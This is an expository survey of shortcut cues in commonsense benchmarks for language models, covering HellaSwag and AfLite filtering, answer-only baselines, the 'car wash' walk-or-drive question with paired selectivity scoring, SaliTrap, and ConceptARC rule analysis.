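The team built HellaSwag with GPT writing the wrong endings and BERT as the filter. One wrong ending advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. The team used how-to articles from WikiHow as well as video captions, and needed endings long enough for people to spot GPT's mistakes but short enough that BERT often missed them. On WikiHow, filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to 35% with one-sentence endings, about 40% with two sentences, and about 50% with three, since longer endings have more room for mistakes. They chose two sentences, and people answered 93.5% of these questions correctly.

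The endings for video captions were shorter, and at first people got only 60% right. The team had workers point out wrong endings that seemed realistic, and replaced them over several rounds until people reached 94%. These changes made the questions fair to people, but they also raised BERT's score, which undid part of the filtering.

On the finished test, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. The researchers estimated that reaching the human score without better methods would take over 100,000 years of computing on one graphics card. But *None the wiser?* (Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues, 2021) reported 85.4% for ALBERT.

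### AfLite

Adversarial filtering needs a large supply of spare wrong answers, and it trains a new model in every round. AfLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced, avoids both by deleting whole questions and using much simpler classifiers:

1. Fine-tune a model such as RoBERTa on a small part of the dataset, then set that part aside.
2. Use the model to turn each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that stays fixed from then on.
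3. Split the questions at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted numbers, on one part and let it predict the answers to the rest.
4. Give each question i a predictability score:

score(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i

5. Delete the questions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round and only if they exceed a threshold. Repeat until too few exceed it or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

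For example, if 20 classifiers predict a question's answer and 19 get it right, its score is 0.95, and AfLite will probably delete it.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) first tested AfLite on artificial data with planted cues. The data points lay in rings, which a linear classifier can't separate, but the team gave 75% of them extra numbers that revealed their category. AfLite removed most of the points with extra numbers, and the task again required a more flexible classifier.

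They then filtered SNLI from 550,000 training questions down to 182,000. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the HANS questions where each heuristic gives the wrong answer.

| Trained on | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| 182,000 random questions | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| 182,000 questions kept by AfLite | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

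This is a good result for a method that was given no information about word overlap. But on entailment questions that need common sense and world knowledge, the model trained on filtered questions scored 53.9%, lower than the 56.4% scored by the model trained on random questions.

Filtering also lowered accuracy on SNLI itself from 92% to 62%, and Le Bras and colleagues suggest that cues had inflated the original scores. Some inflation is likely, because a model can answer much of SNLI from the hypothesis alone, but the 30-point drop doesn't show how much. AfLite deletes questions whose answers are easy to predict from RoBERTa's embeddings. These include questions that contain cues, but may also include questions that RoBERTa understands well, so accuracy could fall even if there were no cues.

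### Reading only the answers

Kavumba and colleagues compared filtering with another precaution, strict instructions to writers. Their example is Commonsense Explanation, which asks why a statement is false. For "The tree chased the cat", the options are that a tree cannot run, that trees have leaves, and that cats and dogs have fur. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) calls this kind of task "intuitively difficult". Kavumba and colleagues trained three models on the answer options alone.

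| Model | Commonsense Explanation | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| BERT | 87.8% | 73.1% | 36.8% |
| RoBERTa | 85.3% | 79.1% | 70.5% |
| ALBERT | 85.7% | 81.1% | 76.2% |

The strict instructions failed to keep word cues out of the options. A classifier that used only which words an option contained could tell right explanations from wrong ones 89.5% of the time. "Not" was the strongest cue, probably because people naturally explain why something is false by saying what cannot happen. Wrong options are often just true statements, such as "Trees have leaves." It is hard to see what instructions would have prevented this without making the right answers unnatural.

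On HellaSwag, filtering worked against BERT but not against the other two models. This supports the common objection that filtering against one model skews the test against that model. When the models read whole questions, RoBERTa beat BERT by about 5 points on SWAG (89.0% to 84.3%) and about 40 on HellaSwag (81.3% to 41.1%). Anyone comparing them on HellaSwag alone would greatly overestimate the difference in their common sense.

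Zellers and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On a version of the WikiHow questions filtered with a small BERT, a BERT three times as large scored 63%. They proposed building a new test with the latest models whenever someone solved the old one. Kavumba and colleagues ask whether RoBERTa got past the filter because it was stronger than BERT or merely because it was different. In the second case, filtering with a stronger model would not reliably hide the cues from other models. Repeating the process also gets harder as machines write better, because it needs wrong endings that look human-written but make no sense to people.

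Their own remedy is to add "None of the above" to every question instead of filtering. They then make a twin of each question by replacing its statement or scene with a similar one from another question, so that the original answer is wrong and "None of the above" is right. After training on such pairs, ALBERT improved from 29.8% to 41.3% on HellaSwag questions that RoBERTa and ALBERT had failed to answer from the endings alone. RoBERTa and BERT hardly improved on them.

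### Large models without training on the test

All these results come from fine-tuned models. *Do Language Models Learn Commonsense Knowledge?* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) tested a language model with 7 billion parameters without fine-tuning it. Given only the possible answers and not the question, the model chose the one to whose words it assigned the highest average probability. It still scored over 26 points above chance on HellaSwag and over 21 above chance on PIQA, the test of practical tasks.

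This is unsurprising for HellaSwag, because people wrote the right endings and GPT wrote the wrong ones. A language model learns to predict text written mostly by people, so it can rate human writing as more likely even if it was never trained on the test. In PIQA, people wrote both answers, so part of the score there could come from recognising bad advice.

The model scored close to chance on WinoGrande and on Social IQa, a test about people's motives and reactions. The WinoGrande result means little because the model was given only the names of the candidates, such as "house". Elazar and colleagues' experiments with damaged sentences were a much more demanding check.

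The scoring method also matters a great deal. The same model's HellaSwag score ranged from 50.8% to 70.5%, depending on how the question was worded and how the probabilities were calculated. One option was the ratio that Schwartz and colleagues had used, which, unlike the commonly used average probability, cancels the advantage of an ending that is probable in any context.

Newer models can also compare all the options before answering, as in Balepur and colleagues' experiments. With this method, Qwen 2.5 32B, a model from 2024, got 92% of HellaSwag questions right when given the scene and about 70% without it.

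### Matching names in questions about pictures

Testing a model on the answers alone can't reveal cues that depend on how the answers relate to the question, such as shared words, which are also a cue in entailment tests. Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, found such a cue in VCR, a test about scenes in pictures. VCR refers to people by tags such as "person1". One question asks what person1 thinks of person2's dress. The right answer says that person1 thinks person2 looks stunning in her dress, which repeats both tags and the word "dress". The wrong answers repeat less, so a model could choose correctly without using the picture.

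The right answer had the most matching tags in 67.8% of the questions, probably because people tend to repeat names from a question when they answer in full sentences. VCR's makers used a model to help choose the wrong answers, but that didn't prevent this pattern.

Ye and Kovashka made a shifted test by replacing the tags in right answers with pronouns and putting the question's tag into the wrong answers. On 16,154 questions, each about one person, the accuracy of four models fell by 4 to 7 points, for example from 69.9% to 63.3% for B2T2. The changes should not have affected a model that understood the pictures, so the models did use the cue. But a model that relied on it completely would have fallen below chance, and all four stayed above 58%.

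Training on questions altered in the same way raised B2T2's score on the altered test to 78.8% but lowered its score on the original. It had apparently learned the reverse cue, much as BERT became biased against passive sentences after training on some of the HANS patterns. Hiding random words in the answers during training, with the share gradually reduced from 30% to about 2%, worked better. B2T2 then had to use more of each answer, and its accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.9% on the original test and from 63.3% to 65.9% on the altered one.

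### An audit of HellaSwag

HellaSwag remained popular for years after models had overtaken BERT. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set. It found at least one nonsensical wrong ending in 84.5% of the questions and a grammatical error in the wrong endings of 39.4%. The right ending was nonsensical in only 1.5% and had a grammatical error in 6.1%. A model can therefore often eliminate wrong endings by their quality, without considering the scene. In 21.1% of the questions, Claude rated another ending as good as the official answer.

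The team then removed the scenes, and the models still made the same choice on an average of 68% of the questions. The researchers conclude that the scene plays no decisive role in those questions and that HellaSwag can't accurately measure common sense.

The 68% does not support that conclusion. A model could choose an ending because it fits the scene, and still choose it without the scene because it is the only sensible one. Srikanth and Rudinger made the same point about entailment. For Qwen 2.5 32B, using average probabilities, adding the scene changed 24% of the answers from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong.

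Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, chose the same wrong ending with and without the scene in 26% of questions, and two different wrong endings in only 7%. In the 26%, the wording of the ending probably outweighed the scene. Scoring by average probability makes this more likely, because it doesn't correct for endings that are probable in any context.

Chizhov and colleagues also released GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of 1,525 questions, or 15.2% of the original. They removed most of the types of faulty question Claude had found, questions whose endings differed greatly in length, and questions that at least seven of ten models had answered correctly without the scene. Small models scored below chance on GoldenSwag without the scene.

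A score below chance does not mean the cues are gone, because without them the models would score about 25%. The team had deleted questions where these models' biases led to the right ending, which left a larger share where they led to a wrong one. As with BERT on HellaSwag, a different model may exploit cues that these ten did not.

### Whether cleaner tests predict more

Removing cues should make a test a better guide to how a model performs on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* with 23 models from six families. They tested the models on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA, and on a reworked version of each, including WinoWhat and GoldenSwag. They then tested the same models on eight tasks closer to practical use, such as recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and tracking a character's mistaken beliefs.

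Three of the four reworked tests ranked the models in much the same order as the originals. The exception was WinoWhat, whose paraphrases also change how the scoring works. None of the four predicted performance on the eight tasks reliably better than its original, and WinoWhat was clearly worse at predicting performance on the task about mistaken beliefs. Its rank correlation with that task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

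The original tests did not predict performance on practical tasks well either. On average, a model's rank on a common-sense test differed from its rank on a practical task by six places out of 23. The tests helped predict how an unfamiliar family of models would do on mistaken beliefs and on a task about physical events, but helped little with sarcasm. Once the researchers allowed for model size, family and scores on tests of other abilities, no correlation between the common-sense tests and the practical tasks remained statistically significant.

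These results are a reason to doubt that cleaning a test makes it better for choosing between models. They also partly support the argument in *FormationEval* that a cue shared by all models doesn't distort comparisons between them, though BERT and RoBERTa on HellaSwag are a clear exception.

The study was also unlikely to detect a modest benefit. Its models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the largest will outscore the smallest on almost any reasonable test, whether or not the test contains cues. The practical tasks had between 31 and about 200 questions each, so chance had a large effect on the rankings. A fairer test would compare similarly strong models on tasks with more questions.

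Cleaning matters more for interpreting a single score than for ranking models. A score of 70% on HellaSwag means something very different if a model that sees only the answers would get 62% rather than 25%, even if every other model has the same advantage. An answer-only test measures that baseline, which a ranking can't show.

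## The car wash question

HellaSwag's cues are in the wording of its answers. The car wash question has only two answers, "walk" and "drive", but a model can still give the right one for the wrong reason. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, some people saw proof that AI isn't very intelligent, while others blamed the question for leaving out information. The question doesn't say that the car must be at the car wash to be washed there, which people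 normally expect each other to know.

### 53 models and 10,000 people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich describes putting the question to the models through the AI company Opper. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only 11 of the 53 chose "drive" on the first try. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times.

| "Drive" answers out of ten | Models |
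|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 7 or 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning, GPT-5 |
| 4 to 6 | GLM-4.7, GLM-4.7 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonar Pro |
| 1 or 2 | Seven models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B |
| 0 | 33 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all the Llama and Mistral models |

About 10,000 people answered the same question through the survey company Rapidata, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the models did better. Some people probably clicked without reading, but if that were the only cause of wrong answers, 57% of all respondents would have had to click at random. The short distance probably misled many people too.

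Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro answered the question correctly on the first try but gave an irrelevant argument. Their argument was that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats, Sonar gave the same argument every time but recommended walking.

Sonar's mistake is easy to spot because its stated reason is absurd. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's results are harder to interpret. This small model was right ten times out of ten, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times. Repeating one question cannot show whether Flash Lite took the car into account or just tends to recommend driving.

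More questions like this can't settle it either, but they show that the problem is wider than car washes. *BrainBench*, by Tang (2026), has 100 questions in 20 categories, with each category aimed at a different mistake. One category has five questions similar to the car wash one, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% on this category, ranging from 0% for GPT-4o to 73% for Claude Opus 4.6. The best score across all categories was 80.3%, by Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, a setting in which it writes a long chain of thought before answering.

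Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, blames the car wash failures mostly on small models and models with thinking switched off. The evidence is mixed. In Wunderlich's test, Grok-4-1 got 8 out of 10 with reasoning and 0 without it, but Sonar Reasoning Pro also got 0. In the *BrainBench* category, extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. Tang's totals imply three runs per question, so out of fifteen answers, GPT-5.4 got two more right and Claude Opus 4.6 got one fewer.

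### A twin without the requirement

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a correct "drive" is ambiguous. A model may choose it because the car has to be at the car wash, or out of a habit of choosing the cautious option. If every question in a test has a hidden requirement, the cautious option is always right, so a model with this habit would answer every question correctly. Li and colleagues therefore pair each question with a twin that lacks the requirement, much as Levesque did with his schemas. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk, but a model with the habit will still answer "drive".

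Let pA be how often a model chooses the cautious option when the requirement applies, which is right. Let pR be how often it chooses that option when the requirement is absent, which is wrong. The model's *selectivity* is

S = pA − pR

A model that always follows the requirement has a selectivity of 1. One that ignores it has a selectivity of 0, whether it always drives, always walks or guesses. The *paired score* averages the model's accuracy on the two kinds of question:

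paired score = (pA + (1 − pR)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

An ordinary test has only questions where the requirement applies, so it measures pA. It overstates the paired score by

pA − (1 + pA − pR)/2 = (pA + pR − 1)/2 = (pR − (1 − pA))/2

Here pR is the rate of excess caution and 1 − pA is the rate of missed requirements. An ordinary test therefore gives a higher score than the paired test to any model that is too cautious more often than it misses a requirement. A model that always drives would score 100% on the ordinary test and 50% on the paired one.

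Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time the requirement applied (pA = 1.00) and 18% of the time when it did not (pR = 0.18). Its selectivity is therefore 0.82, and its paired score is (1 + 0.82)/2, or 0.91. The ordinary test overstates this score by (0.18 − 0)/2, or 0.09. Among the ten models that Li and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first by pA but fourth by paired score.

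### Results on a hundred pairs

These figures come from CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions in which the two versions differ as little as possible. In one pair, the only change is that a lamp replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry. Claude drafted the texts, and five people judged the right answer to each version. A pair could enter the set only if at least four of them agreed on each answer. Of 141 candidates, 100 made the final set. The team finalized each batch before testing any model on it, and each model answered every question seven times in July 2026.

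| Model | pA | pR | S | Paired score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
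| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

All ten models were too cautious more often than they missed a requirement, so an ordinary test would overstate the ability of all of them, and slightly overstate that of the human raters. The changes in rank near the top matter less than they seem to, because Claude Opus 4.6 is only three points behind the leader and the uncertainty ranges for the top five overlap. The paired scores separate stronger models from weaker ones much more clearly.

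Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters, but this comparison favours people because the human score comes from the same ratings used to select the questions. A question was included only if at least four out of five raters agreed on the answer, so the raters could not have scored below 80%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their human figure is optimistic, and a new group of people would probably do somewhat worse.

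The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences, since someone who walks to the tyre shop can't get new tyres put on the car, but someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card still gets the card. The right answers for the twins are the ones the raters preferred, and the cautious option usually works too. A model could therefore identify every requirement and still score below 1 because it chooses driving more often than the raters did. Li and colleagues allow for this by using "right for the wrong reason" only to mean that a model answers the original question correctly but gets its twin wrong, and they make no claim about how the model reached its answer.

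The averages hide how often some models still miss the kind of requirement in the car wash question, where an object has to be present. On the 16 pairs with this requirement, the models chose the cautious option only 73% of the time when they should have, compared with at least 92% on each of the other four kinds, such as a shop's opening hours or what a tool can do. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on the 16 pairs and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right. The same weakness appeared in HOB, the team's larger and less carefully controlled collection of 500 questions, where fourteen models averaged 61.5% when an object had to be present and 82% to 93% on the other kinds.

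Marina Danilevsky of IBM says the viral example no longer fools models because they have learned it from the internet. Even if that is true, they have not learned the general point that the car has to be there. When asked in July whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time.

### How distance affects the answer

To find out how the requirement and the distance combine, Li and colleagues examined seven open models, whose probabilities anyone can read directly. They asked the car wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and each time calculated

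s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. For comparison, they asked about going out for coffee, where the choice really should depend on distance. They argue that if the requirement governed the decision, the curve for the car wash would be flat and stay below zero. Instead, all seven models moved away from walking as the distance grew, in much the same way for both errands. The correlation between a model's two curves was at least 0.80. Wanting to wash the car mostly just lowered the curve by a fairly constant amount.

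| Model | s for coffee, 10 m | s for car wash, 10 m | Average difference between the curves | Shortest tested distance at which it favoured driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
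| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to favour driving at short distances. It got the question right because it barely preferred walking to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it gave walking only about two and a half times the probability of driving, so a modest shift was enough to change its answer. The requirement lowered its curve by 2.5, less than the 2.9 for Qwen3-32B, which got the question wrong. Qwen3-4B still favoured walking after a shift four times as large as GPT-OSS-120B's.

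This doesn't make the answer from GPT-OSS-120B a fluke. Up to 200 metres, the model favoured walking for coffee and driving for the car wash, so it would pass a paired test at those distances. Requiring a flat curve also seems too strict. At 10 metres, the person might want to walk over and check the queue first, so a model can reasonably be a little less sure about driving than at 10 kilometres. But the answer depends on a narrow margin. In Wunderlich's test, which used slightly different wording and asked for a reason, the same model answered "drive" only once in ten tries.

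Li and colleagues measured these probabilities before the models had generated any text. The curves therefore describe a model's initial tendency, which a reasoning model might correct in its chain of thought.

### Knowing the requirement and applying it

A model that recommends walking may lack the knowledge that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may have the knowledge and fail to apply it. Jo followed up wrong answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked. The model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases, but the question nearly gives away the answer.

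*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) examines this with a much larger test called SaliTrap. Each of its 1,145 requests is impossible as stated, with the problem hidden among numbers. In one, somebody plans to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. A model passes only if it points out that the sand would drain out of the funnel and does not go on to plan the trips.

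| Model | Problem avoided |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, are the newest Claude and GPT models in these studies, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

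The low scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests repeatedly and kept versions that models had failed. They used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for this, so the selection may also have distorted the ranking, as filtering against BERT did in HellaSwag. The test also requires models to reject the user's whole plan, whereas in the CORE-100 pairs models choose between two offered options. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model on those pairs but passed only 14.4% of these requests.

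Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but that the framing of the request suppresses it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 the underlying fact without the numbers or the plan, and asked whether it was feasible. The models recognised the problem in 90% to 97% of cases. But the researchers tested only requests where the model had already mentioned the problem and gone along with the plan anyway, so the high rates are unsurprising. They left out the answers that never mentioned the problem, which made up 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers and 60% of DeepSeek-R1's. The models may well know the relevant facts in those cases too, such as that sand runs out of a funnel, but the experiment doesn't test this.

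Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for knowledge of the requirement inside two open models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal values to tell whether the requirement applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The internal values therefore differ between twin questions, but they don't necessarily represent the requirement. The questions came from HOB, whose twins often differ in much more than the requirement, so the classifier may have picked up other differences in wording.

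In a more direct experiment, they also recorded a model's internal values while it read a version that stated the requirement outright, then copied some of those values into the same model while it read the ordinary version. This moved Qwen3-14B's answer strongly towards the right option and had little effect on the twins, but it did nothing in GPT-OSS-20B. The Qwen3-14B result supports the idea that models have knowledge they don't use, at least for one fairly small model. The GPT-OSS-20B result doesn't rule that out, since the researchers changed only one layer of the network.

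### Prompts that ask about requirements

If models have the knowledge but don't apply it, a suitable instruction might help. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. This raised its accuracy on a 100-metre version of the question from 0 to 17 out of 20. In all 17 successes, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it focused on the person. Telling the model what car the person had and where it was parked worked less well, with 6 correct answers out of 20.

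In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) used the same prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 100 right answers out of 100. Jo did not test this model without the prompt, so it is unclear how much the prompt contributed. When Jo put the instruction inside the 60-line prompt of a real interview-coaching product, accuracy fell to 0 or 6 out of 20, depending on the user profile. Only two of the six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. The longer prompt also told the model to lead with specifics, and in one informal trial the model began with "Walk" and only afterwards worked out that the car had to be driven there.

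When Wu and colleagues told models to check first whether the tools and conditions made the task possible, GLM-5.1's score on SaliTrap rose from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. They conclude that simple prompts can correct much of the problem. However, every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a prompt that made a model object to everything would raise its score just as well. Jo's single question has the same weakness.

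Li and colleagues tested prompts on both halves of their pairs. The table shows how much each prompt changed a model's selectivity.

| Model | Think step by step | List the necessary conditions | Break the goal into steps | Imagine the key resource is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
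| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The first three prompts were the main test. Only one of their twelve results was a statistically reliable improvement, a gain of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1. The fourth prompt barely changed DeepSeek R1's accuracy when the requirement applied, but it made the model choose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often in the twins, where the requirement did not apply. An ordinary test without the twins would have missed this harm.

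For the other prompts, the twins matter less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes fixes that look effective until paired scoring removes most of their gains. On CORE-100, none of the twelve raised pA by more than 0.033, so they hardly looked effective even without the twins. Claude Opus 4.6 had no room to improve, but GPT-5.4 still missed more than half of the requirements that an object be present, and the prompts barely helped. The promising result came from HOB, where listing the conditions raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right every time from 65.8% to 74.8%. GPT-5.4 improved both with the requirement and without it, so excess caution can't explain the gain. Li and colleagues say the two collections differ in too many ways to attribute the disagreement to one cause.

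The grading may be one of those differences. On HOB, a language model judged free-form answers after seeing a description of the requirement. Li and colleagues tested this risk on CORE-100 by having GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When they gave it the description of the requirement along with a twin, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the description, it graded all 480 answers correctly.

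This is also a reason to treat the other prompting result from Li, Krishnan and Padman carefully. Using a single model as the judge, they found that similar prompts made models far more cautious on the twins and widened the accuracy gap between the two versions by more than 40 percentage points on average. On CORE-100, where a program read the chosen option directly, the three main prompts never raised excess caution by more than 5 points.

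The results on SaliTrap and CORE-100 do not necessarily conflict. Wu and colleagues started with models that failed most of the requests and often didn't look for a problem, so a reminder could help a lot. Li and colleagues started with models that already chose correctly in most cases where the requirement applied. To find out how much of the gain on SaliTrap is real, someone would have to pair each impossible request with a version that can be done, for example by replacing the funnel with a bucket. A model that had learned to check the requirement would then calculate the number of trips, while one that had only learned to object more often would still object.

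## Grid puzzles solved by unintended rules

A model's answer of "drive" doesn't show why the model chose it. For one family of coloured grid puzzles, researchers tried a more direct approach than writing twin questions. They asked models to state the rule behind each answer and checked whether it was the rule the puzzle's maker intended.

### ARC and ConceptARC

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. It is unrelated to the science quiz of the same name. Each puzzle, or task, usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver must work out the rule from these demonstrations and apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to cut out whatever lies inside the largest rectangle. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

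Chollet wanted the puzzles to depend on a few basic notions that nearly everyone has, which psychologists call core knowledge. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes them in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. One is that the world divides into objects that persist over time. Others concern number, such as "largest" and "fewer than", or space, such as symmetry and being inside something. Psychologists disagree about whether people are born with these notions or learn them early.

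Models usually receive the grids as text, with each colour written as a digit, from 0 for black to 9 for brown. The numbering is arbitrary, but digits have properties that colours lack, such as numerical order. Red is 2 and green is 3, for example, so green has a greater value than red in the text, a cue that a person looking at the picture would never see.

The best program in a 2024 contest scored about 54%. A pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 later scored 88% on a similar set of tasks, which Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough". But the score measures only whether the model's grids are correct. ARC supplies the right grid for each task but no written rule, and *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to tell whether a model learned the intended logic.

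ConceptARC, which Mitchell and two colleagues published in 2023, is a simpler set of puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". Each concept has ten sets of demonstrations, and each set has three test grids, for a total of 480 tasks.

### Asking for the rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, asked models for both a grid and a rule in words on every ConceptARC task. Mitchell was a member of the team. For comparison, they used unpublished data from the 2023 study, in which people recruited online had drawn the grids and written down their rules. The researchers then read the rules from people and from three models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and sorted them into three groups:

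- *Intended* rules capture the concept the task was built around.
- *Unintended but valid* rules work on all the demonstrations but miss the concept.
- *Incorrect* rules fail on the demonstrations.

In one task, each demonstration shows a column of shapes, and the transformation removes the top and bottom ones. People described the rule in nearly those words. Reading the grid as text, o3 proposed deleting any object that touches the highest or lowest non-empty row, which the researchers also accepted as intended. Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size and colour number. It was valid because it happened to fit all three demonstrations, but it had nothing to do with top and bottom, and Gemini's grid for the test was wrong.

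An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. In one task, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude instead looked for the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest box around them. A shape mostly covered by others has few visible cells, so this rule worked on the demonstrations and the test grids. It would fail if a sparse shape lay on top.

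Unlike a shifted test, this method doesn't require anyone to suspect a cue in advance, and few people would have thought to check for colour density. However, a person has to read every rule, because the team tried using language models as judges and found them not good enough.

### Right grids from other rules

Without tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right when given the puzzles as text, compared with 73% for people. The researchers classified the rules mainly using runs in which the models could write and run Python code, where o3 scored 75.6%. The table shows the kinds of rules that accompanied correct grids.

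| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended but valid | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids therefore came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

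An incorrect rule can produce a correct grid because some tasks allow few plausible answers. In one task about horizontal and vertical shapes, the demonstrations suggest that the answer must have a cyan line either at the top or on the right. A rule that ignores orientation will still be right about half the time.

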